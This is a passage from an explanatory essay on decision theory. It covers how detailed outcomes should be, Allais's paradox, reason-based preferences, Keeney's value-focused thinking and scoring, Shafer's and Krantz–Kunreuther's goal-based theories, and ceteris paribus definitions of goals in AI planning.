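The neighbours' tables were identical because their outcomes recorded only who stayed dry and who carried an umbrella. A defender of expected-utility analysis can describe the outcomes more fully. The second neighbour wants to return the umbrella to its owner, so her outcomes should include whether she has done so. Her utilities will then differ from the first neighbour's, and on a cloudless day she will still take the umbrella while he leaves his at home.

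An outcome can also include how it came about, and the economist Amartya Sen calls this a comprehensive outcome. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz points out that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, although politeness isn't a property of the biscuit. Philosophers have included moral prohibitions in outcomes in the same way.

Marrone gives several examples of people caring how an outcome comes about. A man who wants someone to love him could invite her to dinner or secretly drug her, and he isn't indifferent between these even if both would work. Many people would refuse a quick rise to the top of their profession if it came through friends in politics. Marrone concludes that people have many kinds of reason for acting, that preferences about how things happen can't be reduced to preferences about consequences, and that there is no single thing for a rational agent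 to maximise. This is a good objection to his main target, the view that expected utility fully explains how people reason. It is a weaker objection to the theorems, because they don't require the preferences to share a motive. Marrone himself allows that preferences with very different sources may have a single representation.

John Broome, a philosopher and economist, proposed a limit on how finely to divide outcomes. Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. A puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais shows how much this can matter. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets and receives a prize that depends on the lottery:

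| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$2,400 |
| $L_2$ | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 |
| $L_3$ | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$0 |
| $L_4$ | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$0 |

Many people prefer $L_2$ to $L_1$ and $L_3$ to $L_4$. No utilities for the sums of money can produce both preferences, because the first requires $0.34\,u(2400)$ to be greater than $0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$ and the second requires it to be smaller. But winning nothing in $L_1$ means having turned down a guaranteed \$2,400, which most people would regret. If that regret justifies treating this as a different outcome from an ordinary \$0, the contradiction disappears. For someone whose utilities otherwise equal dollars, both preferences are consistent as long as the regret is worse than losing \$900.

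The added detail worsens a problem in Savage's theory, which already requires the agent to rank actions that nobody could perform. She would now have to rank, for example, an action that gives her "nothing, with regret at having refused a certain \$2,400" in a lottery where nobody had offered her a certain \$2,400. The more of her motives the outcomes contain, the more of these impossible actions she has to rank. Jeffrey's theory avoids them, since it requires her to rank only propositions that she thinks possible. But her preferences may then no longer determine her beliefs, because two probability functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely can fit the same preferences.

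Even a full description of a person's utilities can leave her motive undecided. Suppose a neighbour wants both to stay dry and to return the umbrella, and either reason would be enough to make her carry it. We can infer from her utilities that she values both, but not which one she had in mind when she picked it up.

### Small worlds

Savage did not expect people to describe everything that could ever matter to them. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he firmly restricted his theory to what he called small worlds. In a small world, he said, you can always "look before you leap", but in a large world you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. A bet on a coin is a small world, while choosing a career is surely a large one, because nobody can list in advance all the jobs, illnesses and friendships that may follow.

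The theory leaves the decision maker to draw the boundary of the small world, and so to decide which actions and outcomes belong in it. On this view, someone who forgets the raincoat has framed her problem badly, and the theory correctly solves the problem she framed. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, similarly suggests that a person who overlooks an available option may deserve criticism, but for a fault other than decision-theoretic irrationality. This keeps the theory intact by accepting Kowalski's point that the list of alternatives comes from outside it.

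### The charge of emptiness

If an agent may distinguish between outcomes as she likes, she can make any preferences consistent. For example, she might prefer coffee to chocolate, chocolate to tea, and tea to coffee. The usual argument against such a cycle is that it can cost her money. If she starts with tea, she will trade it for chocolate, trade the chocolate for coffee, and then pay a little to get the tea back, and she can repeat this until her money runs out. But she could say that coffee chosen over chocolate is a different outcome from coffee turned down for tea. Her preferences then contain no cycle, and the theory gives no grounds for criticising her. As Marrone says, anyone with a little good will can find a difference between two similar situations, so any accusation of irrationality can be avoided.

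McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a formal parallel in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They consider any system that receives inputs and produces outputs, and ask whether its behaviour is the best way to reach some goal, given some beliefs about its surroundings. They show that if an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs, every deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal for some attribution. One attribution that always works is that the system loses all chance of success unless it does exactly what it in fact does. One could describe a thermostat or a falling stone this way. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a description would ever be a useful explanation, but their framework does not yet rule it out.

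Some defenders answer the charge by restricting the outcomes. An observer might prefer the simplest set of outcomes that fits all of an agent's preferences, which would count against inventing a new kind of coffee for every choice. Broome's rule also restricts outcomes, but it appeals to reasons, since one must already know which differences justify a preference. Other defenders accept the charge and use expected utility only to organise what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. They can then no longer use the theory to tell the coffee drinker that she is making a mistake.

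Bermúdez argues that no way of dividing outcomes will suit every use of decision theory. People use it to decide what to do, to judge other people's decisions, and to explain or predict behaviour. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease threatening 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. A theory that treats "200 saved" and "400 dead" as the same outcome can be used to show what is wrong with these choices, but not to explain them.

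The philosopher Frederic Schick would explain them by adding "understandings", the ways in which an agent sees an outcome. In his example, a surgeon operating on a murderer values "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" differently, although they are the same event. This explains the surgeon's feelings well but gives no standard for judging them. Broome's rule can also be used to explain, but Bermúdez thinks it is circular as a standard, because applying it requires first knowing which preferences are rational.

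He also claims that the three uses are so closely connected that a theory that fails at one fails at all of them. Buchak accepts most of his account of the conflicts but not this conclusion. She says that when we judge a decision, we may consider things the agent couldn't have reasoned about, such as a poor way of setting up the problem. Or we could accept a weaker standard and judge only what the agent did with the facts she had. Buchak's reply seems right. A doctor and a coroner need different descriptions of the same death, but each can still have one that suits their purpose. Her reply does imply, though, that a utility that is good enough for choosing an action may be too coarse to explain it.

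### Deriving preferences from reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, then both associated with the London School of Economics, tried to provide the explanation directly. In standard theory, an agent's preferences over fully described outcomes are fixed and have no source. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, derive them from the properties of the outcomes that the agent focuses on. Let $M$ be the set of properties that motivate her at the moment. She also has a weighing relation, written $\ge$, which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when $M$ changes. She prefers $x$ to $y$, or is indifferent, under exactly this condition:

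$$x \succsim_M y \iff \{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\} \ \ge\ \{P \in M : y \text{ has } P\}.$$

Their example is a choice of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The agent ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. Suppose she has to choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet:

| What motivates her | Sweet cake counts as | Healthy cake counts as | She prefers |
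|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness only | sweet | nothing | the sweet cake |
| Sweetness and health | sweet | healthy | the healthy cake |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | neither |

When she starts to think about health, her preference reverses. She has learned nothing new about the cakes, and she weighs sweetness against health as she always has.

Dietrich and List prove that preferences have this structure if they meet two conditions, provided that the properties shared by any two possible motivational states also form a possible state. First, the agent is indifferent between alternatives with the same motivating properties. Second, if a new property starts to motivate her and neither of two alternatives has it, her preference between them stays the same. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) discuss an apparent exception to the second condition. A man prefers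 McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant until he begins to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux. He then prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, sophisticated food, must also have begun to motivate him.

That reply could explain any choice after the fact, and Dietrich and List take this worry seriously. Testing their theory requires a further hypothesis about which properties can motivate the agent, which situations bring them to mind, or how she weighs them. Even a modest hypothesis has testable consequences. For example, if at most three properties motivate her at once, there are only $2^3 = 8$ combinations of them that an alternative can have, so she can't rank nine alternatives without a tie.

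The 2013 paper extends the theory to uncertainty. Each combination of properties receives a number $W$, and the utility of an alternative $x$ is

$$u_M(x) = W(\{P \in M : x \text{ has } P\}).$$

The agent then maximises expected utility as usual. Suppose that health counts for 2 and sweetness for 1. A closed box has a 0.6 chance of holding the healthy cake and otherwise holds one that is neither healthy nor sweet. If both properties motivate her, the box is worth 1.2 and she prefers it to the sweet cake, which is worth 1. If only sweetness motivates her, the box is worth 0. Classical theory is the special case in which $M$ never changes and is large enough to allow any utilities.

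Dietrich and List think that a classical theorist can't always explain the reversal as the effect of new information. Their example is an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he knows that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. He expects his preference to change without expecting to learn anything. They suggest that the classical theorist could instead say that the agent has fixed preferences over alternatives as she perceives them, and that her situation changes her perception. For example, someone who can't tell a latte from a flat white is indifferent between them, but may stop being indifferent once she notices the difference. This description fits the same choices as the original one, in which the preferences themselves change. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to decide between the two, so the defender can still maintain that the outcomes already included the motives.

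Schwarz likes the theory but regards it as a relabelled form of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in which analysts score options on several properties. The new feature is that the properties can vary. He doubts that the theory explains reasons. Suppose you prefer coffee to tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates you predicts the same choice. Excluding that model would require defining a motivating property as one that really is your reason, and then the theory would presuppose the notion of a reason, which it was meant to explain.

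Schwarz also points out that people have reasons that aren't things they value. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella because you value being dry and the umbrella keeps you dry in the rain. Dietrich and List's properties are things people value, like being dry, while the reasons in Kowalski's subgoals are more like the rain. The passenger on the burning train wants to alert the driver only because she believes that the driver can get her help. A weighing of properties can represent how much she wants to be safe, but not this belief.

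## Setting out objectives before comparing options

Decision analysts help people and organisations make real decisions, from choosing a job to routing a pipeline. They separate what a person values from what she believes will bring it about, and draw a diagram for each. Most accept expected-utility theory but apply it late, once they know what the decision is for and have looked for options worth comparing.

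Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa were two of the founders of this approach. Their 1976 book, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, extended utility theory to people who want several things at once. Keeney later argued in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, that most people make decisions backward. They list some options and only then ask what they want from them, even though an option matters only as a means to something they value. His alternative, value-focused thinking, begins with the values, though he allows for some going back and forth. For example, people who draw up air pollution standards have usually focused on parts per million of various pollutants. If they asked the people affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

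*Smart Choices*, the 1999 guide by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa that Kowalski adapts, turns this order into eight steps. You state the problem, list your objectives, create alternatives, work out the consequences of each, and make trade-offs between objectives. If the results are uncertain, you consider how likely they are and how much risk you can accept. Finally, you ask how this decision affects later ones. A table like the one for the umbrella begins at the fourth step and takes the first three as given, which is roughly Kowalski's complaint.

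### Parts and means

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney first rewrites each value as an objective with a verb and an object, so "water quality" becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer". He then separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve fundamental ones.

One fundamental objective for an oil pipeline is to protect health and safety. An analyst can divide this into the safety of workers and of the public, then into harm during construction and during operation, and then into injury, illness and death, which produces an objectives hierarchy. Each lower objective is part of what the one above it means, so nobody needs evidence that preventing workers' deaths contributes to health and safety.

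The links in a means-ends network are claims about cause and effect, and they can be false. In Keeney's example, following safety procedures helps ensure good construction, which reduces accidents once the pipeline is running. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less environmental damage. They also keep the pipeline running more of the time, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. Because one means can serve several ends, analysts draw a network rather than a tree. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's 1992 book, *Value-Focused Thinking*, the network should include only means the decision maker can realistically control.

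Neither diagram is quite the same as Kowalski's tree of goals. An objectives hierarchy has no "or" branches, because its parts are not alternative ways of achieving the whole. The parts aren't strict requirements either, since a route that disrupts a town slightly more may make up for it by costing much less. The means-ends network is closer to goal reduction, but its arrows mean only that one thing helps achieve another, while the subgoals in a goal reduction are supposed to be enough to achieve the goal.

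Four questions from a textbook by Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly, which *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) reproduces, lead from one objective to another. Suppose someone with two job offers begins by saying that she wants a short commute:

| Question | Direction | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is that important? | From a means to its end | A short commute would give her more free time |
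| How can this objective be achieved? | From an end to its means | More free time could come from a short commute, working at home or a four-day week |
| What do you mean by that? | From a whole to its parts | Free time means free evenings and free weekends |
| Of what more general objective is this an aspect? | From a part to the whole | Free evenings are part of free time |

She could keep asking why each objective matters. Free time lets her see her children, and seeing them is part of a good life, but "have a good life" is little help in comparing two jobs. She has to stop at objectives she can treat as ends within this decision. Where she stops is partly a matter of convenience. Few people want money for its own sake, but she can treat salary as an end because she doesn't need to settle now how she will spend it. Keeney similarly counts costs and revenue among the fundamental objectives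 for the pipeline.

Asking how to achieve an objective can also help find options. Keeney suggests considering each objective on its own, including means objectives, and thinking of anything that would improve performance on it. The applicant might think of asking the more distant employer to let them work from home two days a week, which neither offer included.

An organisation can set out its objectives before it has a particular choice to make. According to an abstract in *MCDM Applications Abstracts*, Seagate Software had grown through more than a dozen acquisitions and needed a shared sense of its purpose. Keeney drew up a set of company objectives from discussions with key people, many of whom came from the acquired firms. There is no mechanical procedure for drawing up objectives. Judit Lienert and her colleagues, who work on environmental decisions, cite a description of building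 hierarchies of objectives as "more art than science", and test several ways of pruning those that have grown too large.

### Scoring the options

Once the applicant has her fundamental objectives, she can score each job on each of them and combine the scores. The simplest method is to add them up. If $v_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on objective $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that objective, the total value is

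$$V(a) = w_1 v_1(a) + w_2 v_2(a) + \dots + w_n v_n(a), \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1.$$

Suppose that only pay and free time matter to her, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Pay (0.6) | Free time (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 |
| Job Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 |

Job X has the higher total. If it also let her work at home two days a week, its free-time score might rise to 0.6 and its total to 0.78. The option she found by asking how to get more free time would then be better than either original offer.

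The weights depend on the range each scale covers, so they don't measure how important pay and free time are in general. Suppose the pay scale runs from £30,000 to £50,000 a year and the free-time scale from 10 to 30 hours a week. Job X then offers £48,000 and 18 hours, and job Y offers £40,000 and 28 hours. With these weights, moving from the bottom to the top of the pay scale is worth one and a half times as much as the same move on the free-time scale. An extra free hour a week is therefore worth about £667 a year to her. If the pay scale covered £100,000, the same preferences would require a larger weight on pay.

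This is why Keeney insists that people state trade-offs in specific amounts. He asks, for example, whether it is worth \$30 million to reduce an offshore platform's annual chance of failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The even swaps method in *Smart Choices* uses such amounts without any weights. The applicant asks how much extra pay would make up for cutting job Y's free time from 28 hours to 18. If her answer is £6,667, job Y is as good to her as a job with £46,667 and 18 hours. Job X also has 18 hours of free time, and it pays £1,333 more than that.

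Uncertainty can reverse the result. If job X's pay depends on a bonus, it might have a 0.8 chance of scoring 0.9 for pay and a 0.2 chance of scoring only 0.5. Its expected utility is then $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.46 = 0.652$, which is less than job Y's 0.66. The scores must be utilities that reflect her attitude to risk, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *Risky decisions by expected utility*, a chapter of the textbook *Making Good Choices*, follows the same order, first using a goal analysis to find the utilities of the outcomes and then applying the expected-utility rule to choose an option.

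Adding the scores makes sense only if the objectives contribute to her utility independently. The glossary of *Making Good Choices, An Introduction to Practical Reasoning* gives an example where they don't. A computer and the electricity to run it are each worth little alone, but together they are worth far more than the sum of their separate values.

According to Keeney and Raiffa, the additive formula holds under uncertainty exactly when her preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities for each objective taken separately. Suppose one coin toss gives her the best pay and the most free time on heads, and the worst of both on tails. A second toss gives her the best pay with the least free time on heads, and the worst pay with the most free time on tails. Each toss gives her an even chance of the best and the worst on each objective, so the additive formula values both at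 0.5. If she would hate to get the worst of both at once, she will prefer the second toss, and the formula is wrong for her. When there is no uncertainty and there are at least three objectives, it is enough that her trade-off between any two objectives does not depend on how well she does on the others, which is a weaker condition.

Keeney and Raiffa also provide formulas for objectives that interact. Suppose that money is not much use to the applicant unless she has time to spend it, so that her utility is

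$$0.3 \times \text{pay} + 0.2 \times \text{free time} + 0.5 \times \text{pay} \times \text{free time}.$$

Job Y now wins by 0.555 to 0.53, although no score has changed. But an interaction is sometimes a sign that the list contains means rather than ends. The computer and the electricity are both means of getting work done, so replacing them with "get work done" removes the interaction.

### Counting a means twice

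The applicant still likes the idea of a short commute and decides to include it. Job X scores 0.2 for its commute and job Y scores 1.0. She gives this objective a weight of 0.2 and scales the other weights down to 0.48 and 0.32, so that they still add up to 1:

| | Pay (0.48) | Free time (0.32) | Short commute (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.432 + 0.128 + 0.04 = 0.60 |
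| Job Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.24 + 0.288 + 0.2 = 0.728 |

Now job Y wins easily, although she has learned nothing new about either job. The short commute was already part of why job Y scored 0.9 for free time, so she has counted it twice. Even a weight of 5% on the commute would have changed the winner. This is the same mistake as giving the office key a utility of its own. Keeney therefore keeps means objectives out of the final evaluation.

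A commute may also be unpleasant in itself, especially if she has to stand on a packed train. "Avoid unpleasant travel" would then be a fundamental objective and belong in the score. But she should score the commute only for discomfort, because the lost hours already count under free time.

The means-ends network helps a decision analyst find options and predict their effects, but it has no further influence on the ranking when she adds up the scores. She can therefore agree with Kowalski about where options come from and still choose between them by the classical rule.

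Analysts and Kowalski differ more over constraints. Kowalski uses some of them to rule out options before comparing the rest, while Keeney treats a constraint as a clue to what someone values. If the applicant said she must earn at least £45,000, an analyst would probably ask whether she would refuse £44,900 with ten more free hours a week. If she wouldn't, the limit was just a rough way of saying pay matters.

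### Goals that create value

Keeney's questions are meant to help people discover and clarify what they value. The statistician Glenn Shafer doubts that people always have values to discover. His *Savage Revisited* (1986) describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, comparing a person's decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not be convincing, and in some cases another argument is better.

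Shafer had worked out an alternative in 1982, in a paper not published until 2016. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains the problem it was meant to solve. To put a utility on buying a new car, a buyer has to consider whether she might lose her licence or become too ill to drive, so her utility for the car is really an expected utility over more detailed outcomes. If she makes up utilities as she needs them, rather than already having them for all the details, the one she gives to the car may not agree with those she would give to the details. Shafer calls this the problem of small worlds. The job applicant faces the same problem, because the value of £48,000 depends on what happens to her after she is paid.

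Shafer proposes starting from goals instead of utilities. For him, a goal is a result that a person decides to value regardless of what else happens. Its value comes from her decision to pursue it, so she doesn't have to work that value out from further consequences.

In the formal version, there is a set of possible ways that things may turn out, and each goal $A_i$ is a subset of it. Suppose that action $f$ guarantees a result somewhere in the set $A(f)$. The action achieves a goal if every result in $A(f)$ satisfies it, and precludes the goal if none does. With a weight $w_i$ for each goal, the score of the action is

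$$U(f) = \sum_{f \text{ achieves } A_i} w_i \; - \sum_{f \text{ precludes } A_i} w_i.$$

Suppose the applicant adopts the goals of earning at least £45,000, with weight 3, and having at least 20 free hours a week, with weight 2. Job X achieves the first goal and rules out the second, so it scores 1, and job Y scores −1. Job X with two days at home offers £48,000 and 22 free hours, so it achieves both goals and scores 5. If a job's hours were still unsettled, the free-time goal would not affect its score.

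This method ignores how far a job exceeds a goal or falls short of it, so raising job X's salary to £60,000 would make no difference. The applicant could deal with this by adding stricter pay goals, such as £50,000 and £55,000. Denœux points out another advantage of nesting goals in this way: meeting a strict goal always means meeting the looser ones. The applicant's two original goals, by contrast, would become incompatible if she learned that no employer offers both £45,000 and 20 free hours.

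Shafer's theory of evidence also lets her leave some of her belief uncommitted. Suppose a friend says that a third job leaves at least 20 hours free. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the friend knows, and she has no other information. Her degree of belief that the job meets her goal is 0.6. Her belief that it doesn't is 0, so the plausibility that it does is 1. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every action, the score becomes

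$$U(f) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(\mathrm{Bel}_f(A_i) + \mathrm{Pl}_f(A_i)\bigr),$$

where Bel is belief and Pl is plausibility. The friend's report makes the goal count for 1.6 times its weight. An ordinary probability of 0.8 would have the same effect, since belief and plausibility would both be 0.8. In other words, half of the uncommitted belief counts in favour of the goal.

Denœux applies the method to a computer program that has to classify an object but may name several possible classes. The evidence gives 0.6 to "class 1 or 2" and 0.2 to "class 2 or 3", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted among all three. The goals, weighted 2, 1 and 1, are to include the true class while naming at most three classes, at most two, or only one. Naming class 2 alone would satisfy every goal if it were right, but the evidence doesn't guarantee that, and it scores 4. Naming all three is certain to be right but satisfies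 only the loosest goal, and it also scores 4. The best answer is "class 1 or 2", which scores 4.8.

If the agent has ordinary probabilities for everything, the method ranks actions exactly as expected utility does, with the utility of each outcome equal to the total weight of the goals it satisfies. The mathematical difference therefore lies in how Shafer treats missing evidence. Someone could accept his claim about where value comes from and still use the standard formula. People have little practical experience with the method. In *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019), Denœux and Prakash Shenoy call it intriguing but say that it needs much more work before people can apply it in the many fields that already use utility theory.

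### Buying insurance for several reasons

The psychologist David Krantz took an early interest in Shafer's work and later developed his own goal-based theory with Howard Kunreuther, an expert on insurance. *Goals and plans in decision making* (Krantz and Kunreuther, 2007) starts with a standard explanation of insurance. Losing a lot of money hurts disproportionately more than losing a little, so people will pay more than their average loss to avoid a disaster.

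They test this on an imaginary household with assets of \$300,000 and a 1 in 400 chance each year of losing a \$200,000 home. Its average loss is \$500 a year, and with a plausible utility function, it should pay up to about \$1,585 for insurance. If the home is worth only \$100,000, the average loss is \$250 and the household should pay no more than \$430, which is 1.72 times the average loss. Home insurers generally charge more than twice the average loss, so the household should not insure the \$100,000 home. Real households buy such policies, and they also insure much smaller things.

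Krantz and Kunreuther think people have goals besides protecting their money. Many owners of fairly new cars would pay an extra \$40 a year to lower their collision deductible from \$500 to \$100. The same people would balk at paying \$40 for a lottery ticket that wins \$400 if they have a collision, although the ticket is financially at least as good. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Kunreuther, participants imagined shipping two vases that had each cost \$200 and could insure only one. Insurance cost \$12 for the vase they loved and \$10 for the other, with the same financial benefit. 63.5% of participants insured the vase they loved, presumably because the payment would be some consolation for losing it.

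To represent such choices, Krantz and Kunreuther rearrange the usual decision table. The rows are plans, but the columns are goals instead of states of the world, and each cell shows how likely a plan is to achieve a goal. In their main example, a homeowner has an 85% chance of no flood in a given year, a 9% chance of a flood that does little damage, 4% of one that does major damage and 2% of a catastrophe. Here are some of her goals, with the table turned on its side:

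| Goal | Buy flood insurance | Don't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Feel that the decision was justified | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Avoid even a small loss | 0 | 0.85 |
| Avoid a major loss | 1 | 0.94 |
| Avoid a catastrophic loss | 1 | 0.98 |
| Avoid constant anxiety about floods | 1 | 0 |

Buying insurance never avoids a small loss, because the premium is itself a small loss. The three loss goals are nested like Shafer's, and each is assigned only the extra value of meeting its stricter standard, so no value is counted twice. One way to evaluate a plan is to multiply the probability of achieving each goal by that goal's value and add the results. With additive utilities, this is the classical calculation in a different layout, as Krantz and Kunreuther acknowledge.

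Their theory differs in that the values may change with the situation. Suppose that just after a flood, the homeowner gives the five goals values of 1, 3, 5, 20 and 5, in the order of the table. Insurance then scores 30.15 and going without scores 27.7. A few dry years later, the value she gives to avoiding anxiety has fallen to 1. Insurance now scores 26.15, so she cancels the policy. She would keep it only if she valued avoiding a catastrophic loss at more than about 97 instead of 20. Many real homeowners do cancel after several years without a flood, although most of them say the risk is about the same as before.

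A defender of fixed values could argue that, after some dry years, the homeowner may no longer feel anxious even without insurance. Going without would then achieve the goal of avoiding anxiety, so the 0 in the last row would become a 1. If she still valued that goal at 5, going without would score 32.7, and she would cancel for the same reason that people stop taking painkillers when the pain has gone.

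Krantz and Kunreuther's evidence from car insurance is harder to explain if people's values are fixed. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers pay less for insurance if they accepted a limited right to sue. In New Jersey, the cheaper policy was the default, and only about 20% of drivers bought the full right. In Pennsylvania, the full right was the default, and about 75% kept it. A laboratory experiment that assigned the defaults at random confirmed the effect. Krantz and Kunreuther suggest that a default can make people want what it includes. They accept that other mechanisms probably contribute, and inertia seems an obvious one.

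They also allow people to use different rules for choosing a plan. Suppose someone compares three insurance policies on three goals:

| Policy | Avoid a catastrophic loss | Avoid regretting a modest loss | Keep the premium low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | OK | poor |
| B | OK | poor | excellent |
| C | poor | excellent | OK |

If she compares two policies at a time and picks the one that does better on more goals, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she goes by the largest difference instead, she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, which is the same cycle in reverse. She could also set a threshold, such as requiring a policy to be "pretty likely" to avoid a catastrophic loss. This would eliminate C, leaving A and B.

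Thresholds may also explain why people go without flood insurance. A homeowner might consider it essential to avoid a catastrophic loss but regard a 98% chance of doing so as good enough. In an experiment that Krantz and Kunreuther cite, participants could insure against a 1% chance of losing \$10. More than a quarter wouldn't pay a penny, while about a fifth would pay at least four times the expected loss. We would expect this split if people had different thresholds, but it could have other explanations.

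### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that people often work out their values while making a decision. Shafer recalls in his memoir, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, that Raiffa and Keeney had long emphasised this. He also says that Raiffa sometimes preferred to call decision analysis "prescriptive", which means judging a method by whether it helps people make better decisions. Both sides also accept that peace of mind and consolation can count as goals. Krantz and Kunreuther say that a utility function with several objectives could represent such goals at least approximately if the values of those goals were stable.

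Keeney disagrees with Krantz and Kunreuther about how much authority the final calculation has. For Keeney, a consistent set of trade-offs is the basis for evaluating alternatives, and an organisation can use the same set in many decisions. People still make the decision themselves, but if they depart from their own trade-offs, they have to explain why. Krantz and Kunreuther regard expected utility as an excellent way to construct preferences in some situations, and "no more than that". They want to consider a variety of rational rules, and they deny that a person always has definite preferences that the calculation could capture.

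Krantz and Kunreuther's own advice seems to need more stable preferences than this. They say that someone may buy flight insurance at the airport for peace of mind and regret it after thinking about cheaper cover in a calmer setting, and they want to help people avoid decisions that they would regret in most contexts. This standard makes sense only if a person's preferences are fairly steady across contexts. They also recommend financial benchmarks, such as bearing small losses yourself. For example, a homeowner might pay an extra \$80 a year to reduce her share of any loss from \$500 to \$250. If she makes a claim once in 25 years, she will pay an extra \$800 over ten years and get back at most \$100 on average. Krantz and Kunreuther would let her pay it if peace of mind were important enough to her, but they would first ask her to think about the cost per week and per decade. They leave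 open which time frame is right.

This disagreement also applies to the job applicant's choice. Job X is better if she gives pay a weight above about 0.56, and job Y is better below that. Suppose her weight is 0.6 when she looks at her bank statement and 0.5 when she is with her children. Keeney would have her think about specific amounts of money and time until she settled on one trade-off, and then follow it. Krantz and Kunreuther could recommend the same exercise, but they would think it had helped create the weight she settled on.

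## Defining goals in terms of preferences and utilities

Keeney's clients work from their values to a utility function. A classical planning program is given a goal and accepts any sequence of actions that would reach it. In the early 1990s, several AI researchers tried to connect the two approaches by defining goals in terms of decision theory. If a goal is a kind of statement about preferences, a planner can search for ways to reach it as usual, and a programmer can then check the planner's choices against the expected-utility rule.

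### What a bare goal leaves out

A goal in classical planning divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, illustrate the problem with this division using the familiar example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get them quickly or after a long wait, they may be good or bad, and it may slip on a peel along the way. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without, but a planner that considers only the goal treats all successes as equal. If no plan is certain to succeed, the goal gives the planner no guidance.

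One remedy is to choose the plan most likely to reach the goal, as Poole and Kanazawa recommend for an agent that cares about nothing else. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, report that this rule always agrees with expected utility only when the agent's utility has just two values, a high one if the goal holds at the end and a low one otherwise. The monkey's utility has more than two values because it also cares how good the bananas are. Most planning researchers nevertheless kept the two-valued model. Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers at three planning conferences in the 1990s that presented an algorithm and clearly defined success, and 55 of those papers used this model.

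*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) shows that goals can't be defined by requiring every outcome that satisfies a goal to be at least as good as every outcome that doesn't. The definition fails as soon as someone has two goals. Suppose she wants high pay and short hours. A well-paid job with long hours must be at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, because only the first satisfies the pay goal. But the badly paid job must also be at least as good as the well-paid one, because only it satisfies the goal about hours. The two jobs must therefore be equally good, even if she prefers one of them. However many goals she adds, the definition allows only three grades of outcome: those that satisfy all her goals, some of them, or none.

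### Better, other things equal

Wellman and Doyle's solution is to compare outcomes only when they match in every other respect. Let $\gamma$ be a proposition, such as "the monkey has bananas", and let $\beta$ describe everything else about the outcome. Then $\gamma$ is a goal exactly when, for every $\beta$ that is possible both with and without $\gamma$,

$$(\gamma, \beta) \succsim (\neg\gamma, \beta),$$

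where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". If $\gamma$ makes the outcome strictly better in at least one case, it is a strict goal. The monkey therefore has the goal of having bananas if it prefers having them to not having them after the same wait and with the same number of falls. Other circumstances may make a goal irrelevant, but they can never make achieving it a disadvantage.

*Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) traces this idea to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1960s, and distinguishes it from preferring something when all other things are *normal*. A person who likes sugar in her tea under normal conditions may refuse it if someone has already sweetened the cup. Under Wellman and Doyle's definition, that one exception would mean that sugar in her tea is not a goal.

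Their example is a person who prefers to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If we describe each outcome by whether she is wearing a raincoat, whether she is out in the rain and whether her dog has fleas, then neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it off is a goal. Staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals.

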